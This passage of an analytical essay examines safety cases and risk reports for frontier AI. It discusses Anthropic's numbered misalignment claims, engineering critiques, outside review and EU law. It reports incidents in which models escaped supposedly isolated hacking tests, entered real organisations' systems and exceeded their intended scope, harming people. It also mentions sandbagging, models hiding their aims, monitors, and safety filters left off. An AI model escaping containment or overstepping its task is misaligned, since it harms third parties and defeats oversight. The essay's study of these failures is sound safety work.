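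Even the apprentice's level is hard to establish, because volunteers in a study don't have a criminal's motives or constraints. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the limits conservatively and having outsiders check the tasks. They consider completeness perhaps the core challenge, since nobody knows how many scenarios are enough. Their template contains no test results, so it shows what a safety case would look like but doesn't make one for any model.

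### When models pass the tests

An inability argument stops working when the model passes the test, because passing removes the evidence that the model is harmless. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since a practice exercise may be much easier than a real attack on a defended network.

This has begun to happen, 22 months after Buhl and colleagues' warning. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August report on an unreleased model, in which the company was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Axios adds that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities.

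OpenAI delayed Astra because it lacked support for the claim that Astra was not dangerous, which is the right kind of reason for a safety engineer. The company didn't claim to have shown that Astra was dangerous.

Developers can restore the argument for a while by writing harder tests. But once a model outperforms the apprentice, a harder test can at best support a weaker claim, such as that the model doesn't match a leading expert. To address the remaining risk, the developer needs an argument about safeguards or the model's behaviour.

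### A risk report with numbered claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much closer to a safety case than a system card is. Its chapter on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, has definitions, a core argument, a section on limitations and eight numbered claims. The table lists shortened versions of the claims, with Clymer and colleagues' categories where they fit and a question that a safety engineer might ask about each claim.

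| Claim | Kind of argument | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability | Would the tests have revealed a hidden ability? |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Trustworthiness | How complete is the record of known cases? |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Trustworthiness | Do the supporting claims rest on separate evidence? |
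| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Trustworthiness | Did the tests include those contexts? |
| 5 and 6. Safeguards are likely, or somewhat likely, to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment | Control | How often do the monitors catch a deliberate attempt? |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Completeness of the hazard list | Who outside the company looked for missing threats? |
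| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Security | Who could tamper with training unnoticed? |

The seventh claim is worth including because it is the explicit claim of completeness that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for in Assurance 2.0, and developers can easily leave it unstated.

Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" in its third claim with four sub-claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training methods actually used, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. It rates the conclusion from each as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can together support a stronger conclusion only if they are reasonably independent.

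Suppose the first source of evidence leaves a 20% chance that the model is misaligned, and a misaligned model is half as likely as an aligned one to produce each of the other three results. If the three results are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 3%. If they overlap so much that they count as one result, it falls only to 11%. Earlier and current models from one company probably share many training methods, so some overlap seems likely, and anyone making the argument needs a reason to think the overlap is small.

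The report's overall rating for misalignment risk was "low", up from "very low" in February. Readers can use such ratings to see whether the assessed risk is rising or falling, but the ratings alone can't establish that a low risk of catastrophe is tolerable. Under a voluntary framework, the company largely decides that itself.

### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) work at the University of York, where engineers developed AMLAS and Goal Structuring Notation. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compares the proposals for frontier models with established practice. It starts from the reason both 2024 papers gave for using safety cases, that nuclear power, aviation and other industries already use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out that this is a good reason only if developers also adopt those industries' methods, and that developers who don't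 should call the exercise something else.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that the safety cases justify release after development is over. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, focus on the decision to deploy a model during a particular period. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines against bird strikes, but the test is one step among many, and the engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design. The frontier proposals mostly argue that a model is safe because its developers tested the finished product and found nothing seriously wrong.

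These cases therefore pay little attention to hazards over the rest of the system's life. Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider, before training, whether to remove dangerous material from the data, and whether a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to read. They want monitoring to continue until the developer retires the model. Throughout, a hazard log would record each hazard and who is dealing with it, and a named person would decide whether to accept the risk that remains.

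Feakins and colleagues also object to looking only for catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as harms on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A badly specified goal is a hazard in a small system too, and Feakins and colleagues ask when it would start to count. An engineer would rather log it early, when it is presumably easier to fix.

A third complaint is that some claims have evidence but no argument. The example given is from the hacking template, where Goemans and colleagues claim that the model creates no unacceptable risk of novel attacks. They support this with a monitoring programme, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

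Getting from those three items to the claim requires arguing, roughly, that novel attacks will develop slowly enough to notice, that the monitors will notice them, and that the company will then act in time. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that harm could outpace the monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model, but they resolve neither doubt. So the York researchers are right about this claim, although the template does give an explicit argument at most other steps.

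Feakins and colleagues propose an alternative diagram. Its top goal is that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below this are two hazardous events: the model helps with weapons of mass destruction, or it hides its real aims. Each has controls during development, at release and afterwards. The diagram covers a model's whole life better than the work they criticise, but it is also a sketch. Its evidence is published research, not measurements of a particular model. In their worked example on weapons, the developer adds safeguards and then accepts the remaining risk without estimating it.

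They acknowledge some of these difficulties. There are no standards from which to derive safety requirements for a frontier model. Multiplying probability by severity also fails if the harm is human extinction, because even a negligible chance gives an infinite risk. They suggest reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, which lets a developer stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company that applied this to itself would be weighing its own costs against everyone else's safety.

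The best available defence of the frontier proposals predates the criticism. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no ready-made method existed, that the wider literature on safety cases might not transfer well, that a full case for a frontier model did not seem feasible, and that novel attacks have no past record to learn from. These difficulties excuse much of what the proposals lack. For example, engineering has little to teach about sandbagging, because a brake pad can't deliberately do badly in a test. But they don't excuse leaving out a hazard log or the steps between a claim and its evidence, since both need only time and care.

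Anthropic's August report partly addresses the York researchers' concerns. It covers a model the company had no plans to release, includes a sub-claim about training methods, and describes monitoring during training. However, it still assesses models that already exist.

### Whether developers should argue for safety

Ryan Greenblatt would prefer that companies not make safety cases their main public document. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt warns of "bad epistemic effects" because researchers whose task is to argue that a model is safe will tend to think like advocates. Nancy Leveson criticizes safety cases in general on similar grounds. Greenblatt adds that the pressure is worse at an AI company because the company probably wouldn't stop if the researchers failed to make a good case.

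Greenblatt proposes instead a report that collects the evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. It need not include an estimate of the risk. Outside reviewers with no financial conflict of interest would check the report and its redactions, and ideally they would write the report themselves.

The post also considers the objection that the burden of proof should be on the developer, and that evidence will be scarce and largely under the company's control. The same evidence could make pausing seem sensible if the public hears that a company can't argue for safety, or carrying on seem sensible if it hears that there is no compelling evidence of risk. Redwood Research agrees that the burden belongs with developers, but argues that demanding safety cases will mostly produce bad ones and that exposing a bad one won't be enough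 to trigger strong action. Developers could still include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

Someone commenting on the post doubted that a different label would change what employees write. Anthropic's August report gives each side something. Its title is "Risk Report", yet its misalignment chapter consists mainly of claims that risks are low or that safeguards will probably work. But the company also raised its estimate of the risk and disclosed a serious lapse in its own safeguards. It did so about three months before selling shares, when it had every reason to look safe. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the sale raised more than $81 billion, and that more than 1,000 people signed a statement criticising the company's risk-taking the day before. (Their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement.)

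### Test environments that were online

Developers test a model's hacking skills in practice networks that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. They usually turn off the model's safeguards first to see what it can do without them, so the safety of the test depends heavily on the isolation.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of such an environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that the company had since searched its records and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems during a test.

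Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

The claim that the test environment was isolated was therefore essential, and it was false. One of the incidents happened in January and went unnoticed for more than six months. Checking the claim would have taken little effort. Before each test, a short script could have tried to reach an outside address and cancelled the test if the connection succeeded.

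That check wouldn't have helped OpenAI, whose environment was isolated until the models broke out. OpenAI would have had to claim that the models couldn't escape, which is an inability claim about the skill being tested. Testers can't assume the result of their own test, so they need an environment that would contain a more capable model than the one they expect.

Isolation wasn't the only weak assumption. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning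 and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The company had described both faults in earlier system cards. If it had kept a hazard log of the kind the York researchers recommend, somebody would have had to decide what the faults meant for tests run without safeguards. Uber had the same problem in 2018, when its trainers planned for jaywalkers but its software wasn't designed to account for them.

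In its search for further incidents, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth case. It found that set while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The larger scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of the scan. By the formula for failure-free testing, finding all four is compatible with a scan that misses up to 53% of such incidents.

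Another unchecked assumption was that Anthropic's automatic filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons were running everywhere they should be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic disclosed in the August report, when the filters were missing from contractors' conversations. An argument that relies on a safeguard needs evidence that the safeguard works and that it is running everywhere it should be.

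### Outside review and European law

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its objections show that an explicit argument lets reviewers challenge the inference as well as the evidence, which a table of test scores alone would not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on the February report, questions the company's use of a staff survey, because METR's own research suggests that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also finds that the argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* would call the first objection an undermining defeater, which challenges the evidence, and the second an undercutting defeater, which challenges the inference.

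METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August report that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because an early warning is useful only if people recognise it before the risk is high.

The terms of review vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. For the chapter on automated research, METR received extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted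 material. The second arrangement is much better, because a veto would leave readers wondering whether other reviews had been blocked.

Both reviews also came late, about ten and twelve weeks after the report, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in the meantime. To influence a release, reviewers have to see the argument beforehand, as they do in Wagner's reviews of autonomous vehicles.

Participation is also voluntary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, though they could presumably have declined.

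The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which goes further than the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Developers who follow it justify why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For a report like Anthropic's, those conditions would include a live internet connection in a test environment and a filter that isn't running.
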